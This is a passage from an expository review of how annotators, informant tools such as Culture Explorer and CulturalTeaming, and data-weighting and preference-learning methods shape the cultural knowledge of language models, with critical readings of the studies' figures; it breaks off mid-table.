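Some people who work on these datasets only label what others have said. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this kind of labelling with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels that community workers had drawn up, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided. Others saw labels from GPT-4, which were shown as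 plain suggestions, shown as suggestions "from AI", or already highlighted on the screen.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, and it rose even when annotators were told that the suggestions came from AI. This can change how a community appears. Majorities applied the label for basing decisions on data to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with plain suggestions, which moved it from last to joint second among personal motives for vaccination. A health department reading the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics.

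The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly applied labels, it averaged 0.47 against labels from annotators who worked without its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from those who had seen them. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, though some of their extra time went to answering a question about the suggestions' quality. Annotators who had seen the suggestions still felt they understood the community better.

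These were crowdworkers with no particular ties to the speakers, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that members of the community might resist more. How much people resist also depends on the task. In a study of ambiguous videos, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators kept only 24% of the model's segments unchanged, and they switched the label between normal and abnormal in 32% of cases. But someone who corrects a segment may still be following the model's division of the video. A list of suggested topics could have the same effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and others in which analysts who had seen a model's topics drew up different lists from those who hadn't.

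Suggestions can influence people in different directions. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for men and women after reading descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions fitted stereotypes and less stereotyped when the descriptions challenged them. Showing several conflicting suggestions might therefore reduce the influence of each one. Schroeder and colleagues propose something similar but didn't test it.

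### Attitudes, warnings and independent first answers

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side.

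Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Most participants had found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. However, a survey at the end of the task can't show whether the new attitude lasts for weeks. After an earlier experiment of this kind, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the researchers still wanted to find out how long the effects last.

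Asking people for their own answer first seems more useful than a warning, although some still change it after seeing the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's judgment and could revise their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing a program's. In their final estimates, they gave the program's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own a weight of 0.55, and they moved towards the program's figure even when this made their estimates less accurate. Neither result shows how much answering first reduced the AI's influence, which would require a comparison with people who saw the AI's answer straight away.

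The main advantage of showing the model's answers second is that the informant's first answer stays on record. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, annotators saw a model's labels only after they had made their own judgments. The labels then helped them notice some clues they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which hinted at the speaker's diet. Researchers could do the same with norms. An informant would write what one should do about an unforgiving uncle, then read the model's answers and revise her own if she wished. The researchers would keep both versions. This takes more of her time, and she would spend some of it writing answers the model could have supplied.

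## Model and informant share control: the Culture Explorer experiment

Culture Explorer, the tool in which the Javanese informant changed "Christmas" to "Idul Fitri", shows informants a model's answers before they write their own. This exposes them to the model's influence, but they can change almost everything on the screen, including the questions. Ziems and colleagues built the tool to find knowledge that matters to a community and that models lack. They then compared what informants wrote in it with the same people's answers to fixed questions.

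### How the tool works

The informant works on a branching tree of questions and answers:

1. The tool picks a seed topic at random, such as weddings. The informant can replace it with anything that interests her.
2. A model writes up to five questions about the topic, all starting with the word "List". She can edit, delete or regenerate them, or write her own, until she has approved at least three.
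3. The model writes up to five answers to a question.
4. The model estimates how likely each of its answers is to be correct. The tool puts a red bar beside answers with a confidence of 0.4 or less and a teal bar beside the confident ones.
5. The informant edits or deletes answers, adds her own, and scores the model's from 0 to 3.
6. She picks an answer to explore, and the model writes new questions about it, which lead back to step 3. If she has changed a question or an answer, the new suggestions follow from her version.

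A full tree with five branches at each of six levels would have 15,625 answers in its bottom row. That is too many for an informant to read, so much of the informant's control lies in choosing which branches to open.

The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated when the paper appeared in 2025. Ziems and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on the latest models. But it also means the red bars marked gaps in GPT-3.5's knowledge, some of which newer models no longer had.

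A model also played a large part in choosing the seeds. The researchers entered each of Brown's human universals into the tool and had it generate three rounds of questions and answers for eight countries: Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United States. They grouped the answers by meaning and used the resulting themes as seeds. A harvest ceremony that exists in only one Javanese village would be very unlikely to become a seed this way, though an informant could still type it in if she thought of it herself. The researchers also instructed the model to ask about "Nigerian culture" or "Indonesian culture" as a whole, leaving informants to narrow the questions to their own ethnic group.

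### What the instructions and bonuses rewarded

Informants were free to choose, but the training video strongly hinted at what to pick. It advised them to approve questions that distinguished their culture from others, start with the answers marked in red, and go deeper into the tree to find subjects that were hard for the model. The narrator's example of a good find was *Dutarikh*, a subject connected with the embroidery of the Gayo people, about which a Google search had turned up very little.

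On top of $20 an hour, informants earned bonuses based on edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Changing "Christmas" to "Idul Fitri" gives an edit distance of 10, while a new answer of 300 characters gives 300. An informant would therefore have earned thirty times as much for the long answer as for the edit that moved a whole branch of the tree to a different feast. Informants earned as much for a wrong sentence as for a correct one of the same length, unless the researchers caught the error in a random audit.

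Informants could still write about what they cherished, but these conditions gave them good reasons to write at length about unusual things. This matters when interpreting their choices as a sign of what their communities care about.

### The same people under two arrangements

The researchers hired 19 Indonesians from 13 ethnolinguistic groups and 9 Nigerians from 7, all through Upwork, a freelancing website. Each did one to five 15-minute practice rounds, with personal feedback from one of the researchers, before moving on to five-hour blocks. The Indonesians worked in Indonesian and the Nigerians in English.

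The informants contributed to three datasets. For the set of model-written answers, they scored a model's top four answers to a fixed list of questions about behavioural norms, and the researchers kept the better ones. For the fixed-question set, they read those four answers and then added up to four of their own. This produced 944 Nigerian and 1,081 Indonesian answers. The free set contains the answers they wrote from scratch in Culture Explorer, 521 from Nigeria and 586 from Indonesia.

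The same people contributed to both the fixed and free sets, so the difference between the sets can't be explained by one group being more knowledgeable. In both cases, informants also saw the model's answers and were told to supply information the model lacked.

The model's own answers scored about 2.5 out of 3 on average, and informants judged fewer than 10% to be completely wrong. Ziems and colleagues compare this to precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct answers that the model gives. A model that names three real wedding customs and omits thirty others has perfect precision but poor recall.

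### Recall@100

To measure recall, the researchers gave a model a question and kept telling it to list ten more examples. Recall@K is the share of the informants' answers that appear among the model's first $K$:

$$\text{Recall@}K=\frac{|\{\text{informants' answers}\}\cap\{\text{model's first }K\text{ answers}\}|}{|\{\text{informants' answers}\}|}.$$

If informants give four answers and the model's list includes three, recall is 0.75. The researchers set $K$ at 100 because the scores on the model-written answers had levelled off by that point.

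This test is lenient because wrong answers don't lower the score, and a custom counts as known even if the model lists it 97th, where no ordinary user would see it. A model with a recall of 0.9 might still leave out most of these customs when someone asks about them only once.

The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether an informant's answer appeared in a model's list. One of them judged 75 of the same cases without seeing GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 64 of them (85%). All 75 were free answers from Nigeria, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o was equally accurate on the fixed-question answers. If it missed matches more often when the customs were unfamiliar, the free answers would look harder than they were.

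| Model | Indonesia, fixed questions | Indonesia, free answers | Nigeria, fixed questions | Nigeria, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
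| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Recall was lower for the free answers in 13 of the 14 comparisons and the same in the other. The difference was statistically significant in both countries for DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and o3-mini. R1 reproduced at least 98% of the model-written answers, which is to be expected since another model came up with them.

The effect is easy to overstate. Ziems and colleagues report in their introduction that models were up to 42% less likely to know the free answers, but the largest gap in their recall figures is 21 points, for Qwen2-72B in Indonesia. For R1, the strongest model they tested, the gaps are 6 and 10 points. In addition, all the Nigerian answers came from nine people. A t-test doesn't allow for this, so one or two informants with unusual interests could account for more of the gap than the significance levels imply.

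The two sets contain roughly the same number of answers that R1 couldn't produce. It missed about 173 fixed-question answers (8% of 944 and 9% of 1,081) and about 182 free answers (18% of 521 and 15% of 586), though the free set is only about half as large. That is an advantage for the free set if a free answer takes no longer to write than a fixed one, but Ziems and colleagues don't compare the writing times.

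### What R1 was missing

R1 didn't know about *baseprah*, a communal meal on Borneo at which people of different social status eat together. Ziems and colleagues argue that gaps like this concern the cohesion of families and communities, not just trivia. They had GPT-4o summarise the free answers that R1 had missed, grouped the summaries, and had GPT-4o name and apply a set of themes. Community engagement appeared in 79.2% of the missed Nigerian answers and 31.4% of the missed Indonesian ones. Funeral rituals appeared in 9.4% of the missed Nigerian answers.

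*Baseprah* is a good example, but the percentages are weak evidence that R1's gaps concentrate in community engagement. That theme is broad enough to fit a large share of any collection of customs, and the comparison leaves out the answers that R1 got right. If 79% of those also concerned community engagement, the percentage would reflect what Nigerian informants like to write about rather than gaps in R1's knowledge.

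### Searching the web didn't help

The researchers also tested GPT-4o with web search. On the Indonesian free answers, its recall was 61.9% with search and 65.9% without, a difference that wasn't significant. On the Nigerian free answers, its recall was 54.8% with search and 69.7% without. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the data is "Google-proof", meaning a model can't easily find the answers online.

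The Nigerian result looks too bad to support this conclusion. If the web simply lacked these answers, searching it should have left recall about the same. Instead, the version with search failed to list many things that GPT-4o had listed from memory. The researchers speculate that search may narrow a model's attention to well-known customs. If so, the test shows that this system used the web badly, and some of the answers may well have been online. The researchers also didn't report the search version's recall on the fixed-question answers, so it's unclear whether free choice had anything to do with the poor result.

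They do point out that the same system did much better on two existing tests, scoring 91.3% on the Indonesian part of BLEnD and 95.5% on the Nigerian part of CulturalBench. But those tests are multiple-choice, and recognising the right custom among four is a lot easier than producing it unprompted.

### The fine-tuning results

Next, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on either the fixed-question data or the free data. They used the preferred answers and, in some runs, also preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

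| Model and training data | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria | CulturalBench, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 56.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Llama, fixed: answers only | 55.8 | 68.7 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama, fixed: answers and pairs | 59.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Llama, free: answers only | 57.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama, free: answers and pairs | 62.5 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
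| Qwen, no extra training | 64.9 | 79.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, fixed: answers and pairs | 63.6 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, free: answers and pairs | 65.5 | 78.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Number of test questions | 16,400 | 18,500 | 22 | 26 |

The largest reported gain is 19.2 points, from 46.2% to 65.4% on the Indonesian part of CulturalBench, which is 17 correct answers out of 26 instead of 12. Llama also got 17 right after training on the fixed-question data, so this result is no reason to prefer the free data. On the Nigerian part, Llama's best result was 15 out of 22 with the free data and 13 with the fixed-question data, a difference far too small to show which method is better.

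On BLEnD, a much larger benchmark, Llama trained on answers and preference pairs scored 3.2 points higher with the free data than with the fixed-question data for Nigeria, and 0.4 points higher for Indonesia. Ziems and colleagues report that the Nigerian difference is significant (p < 0.0001), but BLEnD's thousands of items come from only 500 templates, so they carry less independent information than the same number of unrelated items would.

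Qwen's results were similar in direction but smaller, and none was statistically significant. On the Indonesian part of BLEnD, both kinds of training made Qwen worse, by 1.1 points with the free data and 2.4 points with the fixed-question data.

The free data did at least as well as the fixed-question data in every comparison that used both answers and pairs, even though it contained only about half as many written answers. Its advantages were also hard to detect with BLEnD, whose researchers had removed the questions that applied to only one country, so a model would get no credit for having learned about *baseprah*. The results are compatible with a useful advantage for free choice, but the only reasonably solid evidence of one is 3.2 points for one model in one country.

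### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison can't show that sharing control with a model works better than leaving everything to the informants, because no group worked without a model. To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's suggestions, researchers would need to test both fixed and free questions, each with and without suggestions. Ziems and colleagues ran only the two versions with suggestions. Informants asked to write down customs that an AI wouldn't know, without any suggestions, might have done just as well or might have quickly run out of ideas.

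The subject matter also differed. The fixed questions covered only behavioural norms, while informants in Culture Explorer could write about textiles, food, ceremonies or anything else. Some of those subjects may be harder for models whoever chooses them, but it isn't clear how this would affect the results. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions sourced separately in each language, found that most models did worse on history, cultural symbols and social norms than on beliefs and values, so the fixed questions weren't necessarily easy. A fixed list covering the same range of subjects as the free answers would have separated the effect of the subject from the effect of who chose it.

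The breadth of a question also affects recall. A model asked to list a hundred Nigerian coming-of-age rituals may leave out one that it knows. In an appendix, the researchers tried GPT-4.5 on 50 questions for which GPT-4o had missed at least one answer. One missing answer was *Otu-Odu*, an initiation for Igbo women, so they narrowed the question to initiation rituals for women in Igbo culture. With hints like this, GPT-4.5 found 72% of the missing Indonesian answers and 48% of the Nigerian ones. Some of the improvement may be due to GPT-4.5 being a larger model, but Recall@100 probably also counts some answers as unknown that a model would give if asked a narrower question.

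A more serious problem is that an answer can be hard to recall because it is wrong. Other informants scored the model's answers, and agreed with one another moderately well, but Ziems and colleagues report no similar check of the free answers. Suppose a share $e$ of the free answers are mistakes, or habits of one family, that no model would ever list. If the model's recall of the sound answers is $r$, its measured recall is

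$$R=(1-e)\,r.$$

R1's recall on the Nigerian fixed-question answers was 0.92. If its recall on sound free answers were the same, an 11% error rate among the free answers would lower the measured recall to 0.82, the figure the researchers found. For Indonesia, an error rate of about 7% would be enough. These calculations assume that the fixed-question answers contain no such errors. If they do, as is likely, the error rate among the free answers would have to be higher.

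The free answers could be more or less accurate than the answers to fixed questions. The same people wrote both sets, and the bonus for length applied to both. Informants using the tool could keep to subjects they knew well, which should have made them more accurate, but the advice to go deep into the tree led them to subjects on which few people could correct them. Fine-tuning on the free answers raised Llama's score on BLEnD by more than fine-tuning on the fixed-question data did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a set full of mistakes would be unlikely to produce the larger gain. The random audits presumably caught careless work, though an auditor from outside the group would struggle to recognise a plausible mistake about a local custom.

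The obvious solution is to show each free answer to other people from the same ethnic group and ask whether they recognise it. The four-out-of-five rule in INDICA, the Indian test, would be too strict here, because people may know a custom without thinking to mention it. The study had only 9 informants from 7 groups in Nigeria, so most groups had a single informant and the researchers would have had to recruit more people.

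The same people could also have rated how important each custom was. The claim that free answers are more salient rests on informants having chosen the subjects, but the seeds, the red bars, the bonuses and the advice to be distinctive also influenced their choices. Ziems and colleagues don't report importance ratings for either set of questions. In the wiki surveys, by contrast, respondents voted on one another's additions, and many were unpopular. Some of the customs in Culture Explorer might also prove unpopular if a few hundred Javanese people voted on them.

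### Do newer models still have these gaps?

All seven models in the comparison are now old. The only attempt to look beyond them in the paper itself is the estimate for GPT-4.5, which the researchers couldn't afford to test in full because it would have cost about $9,900. They assumed that GPT-4.5 knew everything GPT-4o knew and added the share of GPT-4o's failures that it had recovered with hints. For Indonesia, this gives

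$$0.659+(1-0.659)\times 0.72\approx 0.90,$$

and for Nigeria 0.84. They describe these figures as optimistic upper limits. Even so, both are slightly below R1's recall on the fixed-question answers.

Later tests show that models still lack a good deal of cultural knowledge, but they use different questions, so they can't show whether the gap between free and fixed answers has closed. In *MSQA*, published in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F-score, 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8. Models with similar overall scores often differed sharply from one language to another. The researchers found that cultural knowledge was more closely related to the likely amount of training data on a culture than to general skill with languages. If so, a stronger model won't necessarily know much more about a small community with few texts.

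*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) comes closer to the Nigerian half of the experiment. Human evaluators scored eight models' open-ended answers to 59 questions about the culture of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times as high on knowledge as the next best model. Among the four models in the middle, neither size nor the source of their training data affected cultural knowledge. But most of these models are no newer than those Ziems and colleagues tested, so the result mainly confirms that open questions about Igbo culture were difficult for that generation.

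Repeating the fine-tuning experiment with a current model would probably require a harder test than BLEnD, because GPT-4o with web search had already answered more than 90% of BLEnD's Indonesian questions correctly.

### CulturalTeaming: people write questions to defeat a model

*CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, divided the work differently by letting people choose the subject and varying how much a model helped them turn it into a difficult question. The method is a form of red-teaming, or deliberately looking for a system's failures.

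The 45 annotators, mostly computer science students in their late teens or early twenties, attended one-hour workshops at an academic institution for course credit. Each thought of a situation in which their culture differed from mainstream American culture. They then made a multiple-choice question about it and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which returned an answer and a confidence score. They could revise the question and try again as often as they liked. Finally, they gave the correct answer, explained it, and rated how common the situation was.

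The researchers randomly assigned participants to two versions. In the basic version, participants wrote the question and the four options themselves and had a standard list of revision strategies. In the assisted version, participants described the situation in a sentence or two and a model wrote the question. GPT-4 then suggested specific revisions, such as adding a "not", making the people in the question more specific, or replacing a wrong option with something typical of the United States.

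Having a model write the first draft saved little time. People took an average of 162 seconds with its help and 183 without it, a difference that wasn't significant. The hints seem to have had more effect. People who got them made about seven more revisions, while those without hints tended to give up on a question and start another. Chiu and colleagues report that people in the assisted group wrote 15.7% more hard questions, meaning ones that very few of the nine test models could answer. They also rated the system higher for encouraging creativity (4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.58).

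These comparisons involve only 15 people with hints and 12 without, because the researchers excluded anyone who had used the system for less than 35 minutes. If boredom led more people to leave one version early than the other, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

In the final set of questions, the nine models correctly answered an average of 51.4% of the assisted questions and 54.3% of the others. But the two best models did slightly better on the assisted questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.7% on them and 71.7% on the rest, and Claude 3 Opus scored 71.2% and 69.9%. The hints had made the questions harder for some of the weaker models but not for the two strongest. This isn't very surprising, since annotators had tested every revision on GPT-3.5. Chiu and colleagues suggest testing revisions on stronger models too.

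Some of the difficulty had little to do with culture. One question mostly tested how a model handles multiple-choice questions. It gave three definitions of a vegetarian in India and a fourth option, "all of the above", which was correct. A model could know all three definitions and still choose only one. Another question, about company dinners in South Korea, did test a norm. The correct answer was to look away from elders while drinking, but most models chose holding one's glass with both hands when a younger person pours. That gesture applies when the person pouring is older.

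The hints changed the wording and left the subject to the annotator. For several kinds of hint, GPT-4 was instructed not to suggest changes to the culture. Ziems and colleagues see this focus on wording as the main difference from Culture Explorer, where an informant's edits also affect which subjects the model raises next. CulturalTeaming gave people more control over the subject, but the model didn't help them think of one. Chiu and colleagues came to see this as a shortcoming, because writing questions turned out to be fairly easy, and they recommend that future systems help people come up with situations.

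Participants were free to choose their subjects, but the resulting set was unbalanced. The workshops produced 252 questions on 34 cultures, of which 32% concerned Chinese culture and 15% Indian culture, largely because of who was taking the class. The instruction to think of differences from the United States would also have discouraged questions about similarities.

The 252 questions became the first version of CulturalBench. The researchers had checked the format of the questions and made sure that each named a culture, but these checks don't establish that the answers were right. The full version has 1,696 questions on 45 regions and 17 topics, and five independent annotators verified each question. People answered about 92% of the harder version correctly, while GPT-4o, the best model at the time, answered 61.5% correctly. Ziems and colleagues used its 22 Nigerian and 26 Indonesian questions,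 but their own free answers did not go through the same verification by five people.

Other researchers later used CulturalBench as one source of topics for *CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual test of practical tasks. They compiled a list of topics from earlier work and had GPT-4o merge, refine and expand it over several rounds. They then wrote examples from their own experience and had GPT-4o produce more, ten for each of 16 topics, to guide the people who would create the test. Some topics on that fixed list may therefore have originated with people who had been free to choose their own.

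## How the mix of topics affects what a model learns

The fine-tuning tests with Culture Explorer changed the topics, the wording and the number of answers at once, so it is unclear how much of the small advantage for free answers came from the mix of topics. A formula for how error falls as training data grows gives a rough idea of how much the mix should matter.

### Splitting a fixed number of examples

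Suppose a model will answer questions about weddings and funerals, and researchers can afford $N$ training examples. Let $w_t$ be the weight of topic $t$, meaning how often it comes up in use or how much it matters there, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let $n_t$ be the number of training examples on the topic, and $e_t(n_t)$ the error the model still makes on it after those examples. The expected error in use is

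$$L=\sum_t w_t\,e_t(n_t).$$

Error usually falls quickly with the first examples and slowly after that. A common approximation is

$$e_t(n_t)=a_t\,n_t^{-b},$$

where $a_t$ reflects how hard the topic is for the model and $b$ how fast its error falls. If $b$ is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the error.

One more example on a topic reduces the expected error by about $b\,w_t a_t n_t^{-(1+b)}$. As long as this figure is higher for funerals than for weddings, researchers gain by swapping a wedding example for a funeral example. The best split is the one at which the figures are equal, which gives

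$$n_t=N\,\frac{(w_t a_t)^{1/(1+b)}}{\sum_s (w_s a_s)^{1/(1+b)}},$$

where $s$ runs over all the topics. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived this formula for groups of people, but the mathematics is the same for topics.

Suppose weddings have a weight of 0.9 and funerals 0.1, the two are equally hard, $b$ is 0.5, and $N$ is 1,000. The exponent is then 2/3. Since $0.9^{2/3}$ is 0.9322 and $0.1^{2/3}$ is 0.2154, which add up to 1.1476, funerals should get 0.2154 ÷ 1.1476 of the examples, or about 188. A proportional split would give them 100. With that split, one more funeral example would reduce the expected error three times as much as one more wedding example.

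Increasing the number of funeral examples from 100 to 188 lowers the overall error by only about 3%, but it lowers the error on funerals by 27% and raises the error on weddings by 5%. Researchers who check only the average could easily miss these changes. Rolf and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the overall error changed little across a wide range of splits, while the errors for individual groups changed a lot.

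The number depends on $b$. Funerals should get 119 examples if $b$ is 0.1 and 250 if it is 1. *DomainPilot* (2026) estimated an exponent of 0.55 for chat data while fine-tuning a small language model, but the model learned chat faster than any other kind of data. Rolf and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, from five datasets that didn't involve language models. Their estimates also differed between groups, although the formula assumes the same value for every group. The 188 is therefore only an illustration. The direction is more dependable, because the smaller of two equally hard topics should get more than its share for any positive $b$.

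A topic's difficulty, $a_t$, matters as much as its weight, $w_t$. If $a_t$ is four times as high for funerals, they should get 368 examples. A model that chooses questions by its own uncertainty in effect responds to difficulty and ignores weight, so it can end up asking about farewell gifts for colleagues.

### Who sets the weights

A company might give weddings a weight of 0.9 because nine in ten of its users' questions are about them. The informants might consider weddings and funerals equally important, perhaps because a mistake at a funeral is harder to forgive, and the formula would then give each topic 500 examples. If they thought funerals were nine times as important as weddings, funerals would get 812. The model learns in the same way in all these cases, which differ only in whose weights the researchers use.

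Giving every topic equal weight is also a choice. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives every domain the same weight because the aim is a general-purpose model that does well in several areas. With equal weights, a subject's share of the total depends on how someone has divided up the topics. Suppose the only two topics are weddings and funerals. If researchers split weddings into proposals, ceremonies and receptions and leave funerals whole, weddings go from half of the total weight to three quarters.

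Researchers can avoid choosing weights by minimising the error on whichever topic is worst. Rolf and colleagues tried this for groups, using book reviews from Goodreads. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, estimated how the error would fall for each genre, and used the estimates to choose the split for a larger sample. This reduced the error on the worse genre without raising the overall error. However, the recommended split varied greatly with the pilot sample. Over ten trials, one genre's recommended share of a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A few hundred pilot answers about local customs would probably be an even worse basis for a precise split.

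### What reweighting can repair

Sometimes the data already exists and nobody can collect more. Researchers can then reweight it, which means multiplying the error on each example during training so that some examples count for more than others. The usual multiplier is the topic's intended weight divided by its share of the data:

$$m_t=\frac{w_t}{n_t/N}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 answers concern funerals and the other 900 concern weddings, researchers who want the two topics to count equally can give each funeral answer a weight of 5 and each wedding answer a weight of about 0.56.

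Reweighting corrects the balance but adds no information. With only five funeral answers, each would count 100 times, and if one described a habit of the informant's own family, the model would be trained as if 100 people had reported it. If there are no funeral answers, there is nothing to reweight. Rolf and colleagues point out that reweighting gives the right balance on average but makes the results very noisy when a group is scarce. In their experiments, it helped most when a group was nearly absent from the data, but a better split would have helped more. On the book reviews, it increased the error.

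Reweighting may also have less effect on larger models, as it did in earlier work cited in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025). One likely reason is that a large model can fit almost every training example, and multiplying an error near zero changes little. A short round of fine-tuning leaves more errors uncorrected, so the weights should matter more there.

A narrower gap between groups doesn't always mean that the neglected group is much better off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu and Hernandez (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which a program had to predict an event that happened to 7–14% of people. Reweighting made the share of missed cases more equal between two groups, but partly by making the program miss more cases in the group where the event was more common. Researchers who reweight should therefore report the error on each topic, not just the difference between topics.

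### When one topic helps with another

The calculation so far has assumed that a model learns about funerals only from examples about funerals. Rolf and colleagues' full version allows for transfer, which is improvement on one topic from training on others:

$$e_t=a_t\,n_t^{-b}+c_t\,N^{-d}+f_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the part of the error that any training data can reduce, $d$ is how fast that part falls, and $f_t$ is the error that no amount of data removes. For a fixed $N$, the best split stays the same, because neither new term depends on the split. But if most of the error comes from those terms, a poor split does little harm.

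The amount of transfer varied between datasets. The performance of a program that sorted pictures of animals and vehicles depended almost entirely on the number of examples from each group. With the book reviews, the total number of examples also mattered. The formula can't describe a missing topic, because $a_t n_t^{-b}$ becomes infinite when $n_t$ is zero. In practice, the model relies on its earlier training and what it can infer from other topics.

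In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it had trained only on their images or on none of them. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them.

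How differently the original model represented the groups internally was a better predictor of which groups needed their own examples than a group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was reliable. If the model already represented two groups similarly, what it learned about one carried over to the other. All these tests involved yes-or-no classification, mostly of images, so the results may not apply to writing about customs. They still suggest an easy check, which is to fine-tune a model without one topic and measure how much worse it does on that topic.

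How much a model transfers from one topic to another probably also depends on what it has to learn. It may need only a few examples to learn a fact, such as the name *salam tempel* for envelopes of money, but examples about other customs won't help much, because a description of food parcels doesn't include the name for the envelopes. A norm takes more examples, since the model must learn who gives the money, who receives it and when the rule doesn't apply. A general disposition, such as deference to elders, is relevant to many topics, so a model could learn it from examples about weddings and apply it to questions about funerals.

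A model can also carry dispositions from one topic to another where they are inappropriate. For example, a model trained mainly on wedding advice might be appropriately deferential but too cheerful when advising someone about a funeral. Re3Culture found that people's priorities change from one topic to another, so a model that carries over the priorities of the most common topic will misjudge some of the others.

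The cultural content in existing training data is weighted towards facts. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The model detected cultural content in 65% of the web documents used for initial training, 12% of the prompts in an instruction-training dataset, 18% of those in a preference dataset and 0.8% of those in a reasoning-training dataset. In every dataset, most of this content was cultural knowledge or general references to things like food and holidays, and less of it was about preferences or how people behave towards each other. Sahu and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on unstated preferences and social situations.

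The percentages are approximate, because even human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. The researchers also sampled up to 10,000 web documents in each language other than English and 100,000 in English, so the 65% doesn't describe the mix in a model's training data. The drop to 0.8% is probably too large for either problem to explain.

### Preference training as a vote

When developers train on preference pairs, they have to combine choices made by people who disagree. They often do this with a reward model, a program that learns from the pairs to give each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the reward model assumes that

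$$P(y\succ z)=\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr),$$

where $P(y\succ z)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability.

The data used to train a reward model usually doesn't record who made each choice or what they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They proved that when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

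One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, even though it only slightly annoys most users and may determine whether the others can afford college. The training data records which response each user prefers, but not how much it matters to her.

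The alternatives don't have to be equally common. In a more general version of the theorem, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, the Borda count is

$$B(y)=\sum_z d_z\,P(y\succ z),$$

where $d_z$ is the share of candidate responses that are $z$. The ranking can therefore change when the candidates change, even if nobody's preferences do.

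Suppose 100 informants consider what a young woman should do when her uncle refuses to forgive her at Idul Fitri. Sixty of them rank going back to ask again first, having an aunt mediate second, and keeping her distance last. The other forty rank the aunt's mediation first, keeping her distance second, and going back last. Going back therefore beats each of the other answers by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers the aunt's mediation to keeping her distance. The table gives the Borda counts for two mixes of candidate responses, counting a comparison between two copies of the same response as a tie.

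| Mix of candidate responses | Go back | Ask an aunt | Keep her distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% go back, 45% aunt, 10% distance | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 |
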